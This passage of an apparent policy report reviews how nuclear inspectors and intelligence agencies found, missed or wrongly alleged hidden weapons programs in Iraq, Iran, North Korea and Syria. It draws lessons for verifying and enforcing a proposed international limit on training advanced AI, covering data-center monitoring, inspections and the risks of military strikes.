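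The production plant was at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. It cost an estimated $2–3 billion, and Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 calutrons. Workers began installing them in January 1990, and a year later they had 8 running and 17 more in assembly. If all 70 had worked as designed, they would have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The plant actually produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of only 4 percent. Davis and Kay estimated that the whole program cost perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

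Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), American agencies judged in November 1989 that Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical help. The State and Energy Departments dissented, putting the earliest possible date in the late 1990s. The agencies knew of only two nuclear locations, Tuwaitha and a phosphate plant at Al Qaim that extracted uranium as a byproduct. Robert Kelley, who took part in the later inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) that the IAEA did not know about the uranium production at Al Qaim.

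The best evidence came from Iraq's purchases abroad. In early 1990, officials stopped Iraqi attempts to buy parts for gas centrifuges from German and Swiss suppliers. These centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. A sting operation at Heathrow Airport also caught Iraqis buying capacitors well suited to setting off a nuclear weapon. But these discoveries drew attention to centrifuges, whose specialized steel and components were subject to export controls. Calutron parts were ordinary goods that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered the large iron magnet cores from Europe in rough form so that their purpose was not obvious. Experts who thought calutrons were obsolete were not looking for them. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error by governments, the IAEA and independent specialists.

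When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments*. A pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced analysts that the plant was important. American commanders still thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory when their bombers destroyed it. American forces never attacked Furat, a site for making centrifuges, because they thought it was a general industrial plant, according to *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*, a 1991 Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times.

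Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. An assessment in the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that Iraq could have had its first weapon in 1993 at the earliest, two years sooner than officials had believed before the war. Both estimates assume that the Iraqis would have overcome their technical problems. One of the calutrons was available only 15 to 25 percent of the time, against a target of 55 percent, and Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work.

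Iraq also tried a faster route to a bomb, using material that the IAEA was already monitoring. *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reports that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a single bomb by April 1991 from the enriched uranium in its reactor fuel. IAEA inspectors visited in November 1990 and concluded that they could account for all the material under safeguards, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Their finding suggested that Iraq had not yet diverted the fuel, but gave little indication of whether it would do so in the next few months. American analysts had considered that possibility the same autumn. They believed that Iraq had enough fuel for at least one device but probably lacked a finished design.

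### How the calutrons came to light

In April 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq first denied having any material usable in a weapon. The first inspection team arrived in May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Some buildings seemed to have been damaged further after the bombing, and someone had scattered debris to hide what had gone on there. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose but could not explain it.

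The explanation came from outside the inspectorate. During the team's visit, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on an enormous electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. Veterans of the American calutron program studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and experts realized that the discs were probably magnets.

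A second team went looking for the calutron parts. On June 23 Iraqi guards kept it out of a military base where inspectors could see crates through the fence, and when they got in three days later the base was empty. On June 28 the team arrived without notice at another base. While the guards argued at the gate, inspectors on a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving from the rear. Their colleagues drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed the calutron parts on the trucks, and Iraqi security men fired at them. Facing the threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment programs on July 7, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized papers in Baghdad that proved Iraq had been designing a bomb. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to try to get the papers back.

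Surprise made a large difference. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every earlier inspection attempt and had defeated all of them by deception or by refusing entry. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give a host country 24 hours to open a suspect site. The country could not remove a large data center's power lines and cooling equipment in that time, but it could remove a cluster of 16 H100s, which would fit in a van. A magnet from Tarmiya, by comparison, weighed more than 50 tons.

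Even with powers no peacetime inspectorate has had, the inspectors needed help to uncover the whole program. They learned of the 1990 crash effort only in August 1995, after the official who had supervised Iraq's weapons programs left the country and the government rushed to disclose what he might reveal. Baute says the inspectors had uncovered the broad extent of the program well before then, and by early 1994 they had overseen the removal or destruction of nearly all its material and equipment.

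### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's secret plants used centrifuges. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed that Iran was building an underground nuclear facility at Natanz. Many people believe Israeli intelligence supplied the information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, dates the start of construction to 2001.

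The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the reports that September and arranged to visit in October, but did not go until February 2003. He described the visit in a June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). A pilot plant already held more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 planned centrifuges, and Iran was also building a commercial plant for over 50,000.

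Keeping the construction secret did not necessarily break the rules. Iran's agreement required it to describe a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 1992 the IAEA had asked countries to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran did not accept that change until after ElBaradei had toured Natanz. Iran's clearer violations were importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the IAEA and using some of them in experiments.

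Environmental sampling helped inspectors show that Iran was still concealing part of its work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and a laboratory examines the microscopic particles they pick up. Uranium particles can reveal how highly enriched the material was, even if the equipment is gone. Inspectors wanted to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iranian officials insisted that no nuclear material had been used there and at first refused access and sampling. They let inspectors into part of the workshop in March 2003 and the rest in May, and inspectors took samples in August.

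The laboratory found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop between 1998 and 2002, using 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas that officials had earlier said was lost through leaking valves. Iran blamed the enriched particles on contamination from imported parts and said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent. The IAEA was still investigating that explanation when it issued a second report in November (IAEA, 2003). The samples did not establish how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they made its original account very hard to maintain.

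Western intelligence found the other plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity* (Heinrich, 2009) cites Western diplomats who said Iran came forward only after learning that their spy services knew about the plant. When inspectors visited in late October, construction was well advanced. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none were installed. Iran planned to open it in 2011.

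Iran claimed to have started work on the Qom enrichment plant in the second half of 2007. Satellite images suggested an earlier start but did not give a clear date. The IAEA saw activity at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, according to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) put the start of work on the plant between January 2006 and June 2007. Iranian documents that Israel later seized also contradict Iran's date, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favors a hard line on Iran (FDD, 2019). Iran therefore kept the project secret for at least two years and perhaps seven.

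The date mattered because Iran said it still did not have to report a plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted the stricter rule in 2003 and could not withdraw from it unilaterally. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog* reported that the agency also could not rule out other hidden sites.

These discoveries were more timely than the one in Iraq. Outsiders learned of both Natanz and Fordow while they were under construction, and governments had years to respond. But they did not discover the whole program early. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Iran Nuclear*, by 2005 the IAEA had documented Iranian work on nuclear fuel technology going back as much as 18 years, much of it long undeclared.

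### The Additional Protocol

Between 1991 and 1993, IAEA members confirmed that inspectors had to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as accurate. The agency began to assess each country as a whole, using satellite images, news reports and information from other governments. It then proposed new powers, and its board approved them in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt an additional protocol must tell the IAEA more about their nuclear activities and about some facilities that hold no nuclear material. They must also let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples there.

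Baute argues that inspectors with such powers would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. His argument is convincing because inspectors were already visiting the site. It is less clear that they would have identified Tarmiya, because somebody would first have had to doubt that it was a transformer factory.

The larger weakness is that countries can refuse the protocol. By September 2021, 132 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, so a refusal at least stands out. Iran signed in December 2003 and followed the protocol for a time without ratifying it, but had stopped by the time Fordow was revealed. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 until February 2021. A country with something to hide can accept the extra inspections when it wants to reassure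 others and end them when relations worsen.

Without a protocol, the IAEA must rely on special inspections, which it has rarely used. Kelley counts two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency has in effect forfeited the right to demand them. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation and can cause a diplomatic crisis, so inspectors prefer to arrange informal visits. The challenge inspections in the draft ASI agreement could fall out of use for the same reason. Holding several every year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation, could help because a request would not imply guilt.

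Governments have also disputed inspectors' right to search. According to Rockwood, in a dispute that Russia began in 2012, some countries argued that the IAEA could follow up signs of undeclared work but had no right to go looking for them. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general during the Iraq inspections, had already answered this argument in 1995 with the old joke about a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Blix also accepted that no inspection system could give absolute assurance that a country was hiding nothing.

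### Comparing reactors with data centers

Inspectors can visit declared data centers, install monitoring equipment and check the records, as they can at declared reactors. Baker thinks nuclear arms control has already managed problems as hard as verifying AI training on thousands of specialized chips. His conclusion applies to hardware that inspectors can reach. It depends on governments first developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing, and it assumes that ordinary consumer chips do not offer a way around the rules. Inspectors could avoid repeating the mistake at Tuwaitha by monitoring every building on a site and all the power going into the site.

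Past AI work would be harder to uncover. Uranium particles exposed the tests at Kalaye a year or more after they ended, but a computation leaves no such residue on a chip. The evidence would be logs, electricity records, the finished model and staff members' memories, and a government could destroy or falsify the records and hide the model. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the chips while they were running. They could still catch a false account by comparing independent records. A data center's power use might not match the work its owner had reported, much as the missing gas at Kalaye did not match Iran's account.

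Diverting a data center would also be much faster than diverting nuclear fuel. Iraq gave itself about eight months to turn reactor fuel into a bomb and did not succeed. The owner of a data center can change its use by loading different software. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's upper limit for training a model, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 28 hours. Reaching that limit would not by itself produce ASI, but two inspections a year would be useless against a violation that takes a day, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring of declared clusters.

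The nuclear record is only partly encouraging about finding undeclared sites. Tarmiya's substation could deliver 175 megawatts, enough to run more than 100,000 H100s at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. A data center that large would be hard to hide from satellites, but analysts saw Tarmiya and did not understand what it was. They also expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Inspectors looking for large clusters of Nvidia chips could make a similar mistake if a covert program used other hardware or an unfamiliar training method. This is another reason for the draft's restrictions on research.

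Inspectors would need time to check even an honest country. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons, and it later gave inspectors almost complete access to its former program. Kelley says the inspectors had a reasonably complete understanding of its nuclear material within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of it was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. The draft ASI agreement would give countries 120 days to find their AI chips. That may be enough for a cooperative government to produce a good list, but other governments could not be confident so soon that the list was complete.

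Other governments also had more time to respond to Natanz and Fordow than they might have with a hidden data center. A centrifuge plant has to run for months before it can produce enough material for a bomb, and spies found Fordow about two years before it was due to open. If spies found a data center only after its chips were running, the owner might already have trained a model and copied it elsewhere. To get the same warning as at Fordow, they would have to discover the project while its builders were still collecting chips or connecting the power.

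## What happened after discovery: North Korea, attacks on nuclear sites, and the false case against Iraq

Early detection is useful only if someone then stops the program. In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration within months of starting work in 1992, but the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments have also tried to stop programs by bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria and enrichment plants in Iran, with mixed results. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

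### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to accept inspections, but it took more than six years. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) describes the declaration North Korea submitted in May 1992. It listed a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant, where chemists separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990.

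Reprocessing produces plutonium and radioactive waste, and the mix of isotopes in each reflects the history of the fuel. Plutonium slowly turns into americium after separation, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples did not fit North Korea's declaration. Hans Blix, briefing the Security Council in April 1993, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. It had probably reprocessed fuel several times. The analysis could not determine whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

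A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste. The United States gave them satellite pictures of two suspicious sites at Yongbyon. IAEA officials had already visited one, a building that the North Koreans said had only one floor. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, workers had buried what looked like a waste store, erased the road to it and planted trees.

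North Korea said both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples. In February 1993 Blix formally demanded a special inspection, the first the IAEA had sought at an undeclared site. The agency's board saw the satellite pictures and backed him within days. On March 12 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

### The 1994 deal and its collapse

The Security Council responded that May by voting to "invite" North Korea to honor its obligations, and even then China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect but kept obstructing the inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its working reactor so quickly and haphazardly that the inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, which was the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

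The United States prepared for war. William Perry, the defense secretary, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later wrote that North Korea was a few months from extracting enough plutonium for about six bombs. They had plans to strike Yongbyon and to mobilize hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. North Korea had massed artillery and rockets near the border, within reach of South Korea's crowded cities. The South Korean defense minister told Perry, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," according to a document the National Security Archive (2014) published. Dick Cheney, defense secretary under the previous president, had rejected an attack, according to the National Security Archive (2017).

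Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and returned with the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two modern power reactors, costing about $4 billion, and the United States would arrange fuel oil supplies in the meantime. North Korea did not have to open the two waste sites until much of the reactor work was complete, at least five to seven years later. In Fischer's reading, the United States decided that it could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had but could not accept its making more. The CIA thought the existing plutonium was enough for one bomb, possibly two.

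The freeze achieved a good deal. One of the unfinished reactors was due to open in 1995 and could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, or 35 to 70 by 2002 if it had opened on time and run at that rate. American critics objected to rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, and they feared that other countries would copy it.

In the summer of 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea also had a secret program to enrich uranium. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack 2003) argues that both governments were already dissatisfied with the deal, and that the accusation gave each a reason to abandon it. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang that October. American officials said the North Koreans eventually admitted to the program, but North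 Korea has denied making any admission.

The deal fell apart quickly, according to Kerr's *North Korea Chronology*. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disrupted its surveillance equipment and expelled its inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. No country had left the treaty before. That April it told American officials that it had nuclear weapons and had finished reprocessing the fuel from the frozen reactor. It first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea now has perhaps 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more.

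The intelligence about North Korea's uranium program was weaker than it sounded. In November 2002 the CIA said North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could supply enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by about the middle of the decade. Later CIA reports were vaguer, and in 2007 American officials conceded that the evidence was sketchy, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) recounts. Still, the suspicion had some basis. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a modern centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, though his visit could not establish how far the program had advanced by 2002.

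*Did North Korea Cheat?*, written after the deal collapsed, argued that the plutonium was the more immediate threat, and events support that. The United States and its partners cut off the oil over a uranium program of unknown size, and North Korea cited the cutoff as its reason for ending a plutonium freeze that inspectors were monitoring. Hecker argues, in slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), that North Korea pursued weapons and diplomacy together and that Washington missed chances to exploit this. A more patient response might have preserved the freeze for longer, but it would still have left the old plutonium unexplained. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that the agency expected to need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, and that North Korea would not discuss the work.

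### Bombing Iraq's reactor and Syria's

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, Iraq's French-built reactor, in less than two minutes on June 7, 1981, before it had started up. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. But Reiter thinks the reactor was a poor way to get one. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who worked there every day. France could have responded by cutting off the fuel.

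After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison to work on a secret bomb. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, which would let inspectors confirm that the reactor was gone. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories.

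Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear capability. She described the Iraqi effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by USC Dornsife. The State Department also warned that the raid might have done more harm than good, according to a declassified assessment reported by The Independent (2021).

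Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later headed Israeli military intelligence, defends the raid in *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 paper from the Israeli research institute INSS. He argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria delayed both programs much longer than engineers would have predicted, because wars and other crises intervened before either country could rebuild. Another defender, Jeremy Tamsett, argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which it had not mastered by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's estimate.

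The delay in Iraq also owed a lot to Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. Yadlin is right that Iraq never got a bomb, and the raid may have helped. But after Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners watched every day, Iraq replaced it with a much larger program that they did not know about.

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a better argument for force. Syria was secretly building the reactor near Deir ez-Zor with North Korean help. Inspectors didn't know about it, so bombing it could not reduce their access. Israel first asked President George W. Bush to destroy it, and he refused. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that his intelligence agencies were confident the building held a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Israel then bombed it without claiming responsibility. Yadlin thinks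 this silence let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating, because he could deny that anything important had happened. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor, though the country was in a civil war from 2011.

Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that an attack is more likely to work against a country with little nuclear infrastructure. Such a country may decide that starting again would cost too much, especially if foreign suppliers become wary. A country that can already make material for bombs will recover faster, and the attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. She gave Iran as an example of such a country.

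### The strikes on Iran

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. On June 12 Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency's inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The fate of Iran's enriched uranium is unknown. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks started. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so it could supply about ten bombs after further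 enrichment. Al-Monitor (2026) calls 60 percent a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Early in 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures that September and canceled them in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable". The United States and Israel attacked again from February 28, 2026. As of November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. They still did not know exactly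 where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The attacks clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. They may have done less to prevent it from making a few bombs, because a modest number of centrifuges could finish enriching the existing stock. The IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. Inspectors had checked nearly all the uranium enriched to 60 percent themselves before the strikes, but now nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is.

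### The weapons Iraq no longer had

UN inspectors destroyed many of Iraq's weapons after the 1991 war but left the country in December 1998. For the next four years, foreign governments relied on old records, satellite pictures and defectors. In September 2002, a British government dossier said Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. An American National Intelligence Estimate the next month judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

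Much of the nuclear case depended on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that the evidence showed a revived weapons program. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. This claim came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question. Governments had good reason to listen to defectors, who had exposed Biopreparat and the calutrons, but Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made his claim up.

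Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere. Blix, who now led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, oversaw 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. His teams found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy. On March 7, 2003, ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix estimated that the remaining questions would take months to resolve, but the invasion began on March 20.

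The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. Its first leader, David Kay, who had helped uncover the calutrons, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong" about Iraq's weapons. The group's final report in 2004 concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned its biological program by 1996. Saddam had hoped to start again once sanctions ended.

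In Britain the Butler review, an official inquiry that also reported in 2004, found no deliberate distortion of the intelligence. But it found that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified, and that later checks had cast doubt on many of the human sources. It attributed part of the error to analysts overcorrecting for how much they had missed in Iraq before 1991. Their worst-case estimates lost the original caveats and became conventional wisdom.

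Iraq could not prove its innocence because it had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and few records. It said it had made 8,500 liters of anthrax and poured away what was left, but the inspectors could not verify either amount. Iraq offered to have the soil tested at the dump, but Blix warned that the results would still be open to interpretation. Years of lying had also made Iraq's true statements hard to believe. Hussein Kamel, the official whose defection in 1995 led Iraq to disclose its crash effort, had told UN inspectors that the weapons were gone. The Survey Group thought Saddam was also content to leave some doubt in order to deter Iran.

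### Responding to a suspected AI project

Scher and colleagues' draft would set deadlines and penalties in advance, partly to avoid the indecision that followed North Korea's violation. But the NPT system also had a procedure, and after the IAEA's board promptly followed it, the major powers disagreed about how hard to press North Korea, which China did not want to isolate. A council run by the United States and China could split in the same way over a project in a country friendly to one of them. If it did, the draft would let any party with "credible evidence" act alone, so the most alarmed government would decide the response.

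Governments could instead pay a violator to stop. Shutting down chips is easier than bombing them, and inspectors could check that they stayed off. But the Agreed Framework left North Korea's past nuclear work unexplained, and an AI agreement could not safely do the same. North Korea's old plutonium was enough for one or two bombs, while a finished model can be copied without limit. Inspectors would need to know what the project had already trained before governments agreed on a payment.

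Force would be least credible against the countries most able to build ASI. North Korea deterred an American attack in 1994 with conventional artillery, before anyone knew whether it had a bomb. China and the United States have large nuclear arsenals, and neither is likely to bomb the other's data centers because of an intelligence estimate. The military threat in the draft would therefore apply mostly to weaker countries. It could still stop a company or a superpower from moving a forbidden project to a small state.

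Against a weaker country, the attacker would also have to choose the right moment. According to Yadlin, an attack on a reactor is feasible early in construction but hard to justify, and by the time the danger is obvious, the reactor contains radioactive fuel and is too hazardous to bomb. A data center poses no such hazard, but bombing it achieves much less once the trained model has been copied elsewhere. The best time to attack would be before training started, when the evidence of a violation would be weakest.

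Bombing would teach other governments to hide their chips better. Reiter writes that after Osirak, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned to disperse and conceal their facilities. An AI developer could split its hardware among small sites, though that would make training slower and more difficult. A bombed country might also bar inspectors from its declared data centers, as Iran did from its bombed nuclear sites. The attacker would have one advantage, because a violator would have trouble replacing AI chips if the moratorium controlled their supply, whereas Iran makes its own centrifuges.

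Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state hiding a nuclear program may switch to "sprinting", or racing openly for a bomb, if it fears exposure. North Korea did something like this in 2003, then took more than three years to test a weapon. An AI project with its chips already running could start sprinting the day it was discovered. Inspectors might therefore want to secure the hardware before announcing what they had found, but that would require the host government's cooperation or an attack.

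The Iraq war shows the danger of acting on "credible evidence" first and reviewing the decision afterward. In 2002 most Western governments found the evidence credible, including some that opposed the war. AI chip purchases, like Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, would often have an innocent explanation. In 2003 the inspectors were closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, which is a good reason to send inspectors in before using force. But Blix wanted months for inspections, and the parties to an AI agreement might think they had only weeks.

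A false alarm can also make governments doubt the next warning. Bush was asked to bomb Syria's reactor four years after the invasion of Iraq. His agencies were right about the reactor, but he wanted firmer evidence of a weapons program than they could give him. After one mistaken strike on a data center, the parties to a moratorium would probably demand more proof before the next, even when waiting was dangerous.

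Requiring chip owners to prove compliance would make cheating harder, but it could also put an innocent country in Iraq's position. Chips break, companies go bankrupt, and some owners will have bought smuggled chips that they would rather destroy than declare. If they destroy them in secret, their government may be unable to show years later that the chips are not in a hidden cluster. The parties could reduce this risk by offering an amnesty for undeclared chips at the start and having inspectors record the serial numbers and then watch the chips being shredded.

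## Counts across many cases: how often hidden programs are found, missed or wrongly alleged

Historians write about Biopreparat and Tarmiya partly because outsiders got them badly wrong, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. Several researchers have therefore counted successes as well as failures across longer lists of treaties, intelligence estimates and accusations.

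### Nuclear inspections

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, he checked whether any party had attempted a serious violation and whether anyone had noticed, relying mainly on reports by the IAEA and NTI. The strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure in any of the three, but older, weaker systems had several.

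Most of the failures happened under the IAEA's ordinary safeguards, without the Additional Protocol. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that the agency did not notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. None of these countries got a bomb, because others discovered the program or the government gave it up first. Baker counts seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, these six and North Korea. Only North Korea succeeded, and it had announced its withdrawal from the treaty years before its first test. The record owes something to luck, since it took a war to expose Iraq's program.

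Inspectors did much better at declared sites. No country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, and random sampling makes that practical. If a cheat has tampered with 1 in 20 containers in a large store, a random sample of 45 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance (for *n* containers, the chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ). Inspectors could sample chips in a declared data center in the same way, but not at undeclared sites, because they would have no list to sample from.

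The IAEA has investigated undeclared sites in four countries, and its own routine work did not lead it to the hidden site in any of them. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers granted after the war. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore share the credit for the good overall record, and an ASI inspectorate working alone would probably do worse.

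The Additional Protocol has a clean record partly because few countries have tested it. Baker found no known attempt to build a secret plant for making bomb material in a country that was applying the protocol. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspect locations and found traces of processed uranium at each. The protocol may deter cheats, or cheats may decline to sign it, and we can't tell which from Baker's count. Evaluating countries is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with a protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities.

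### Missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons

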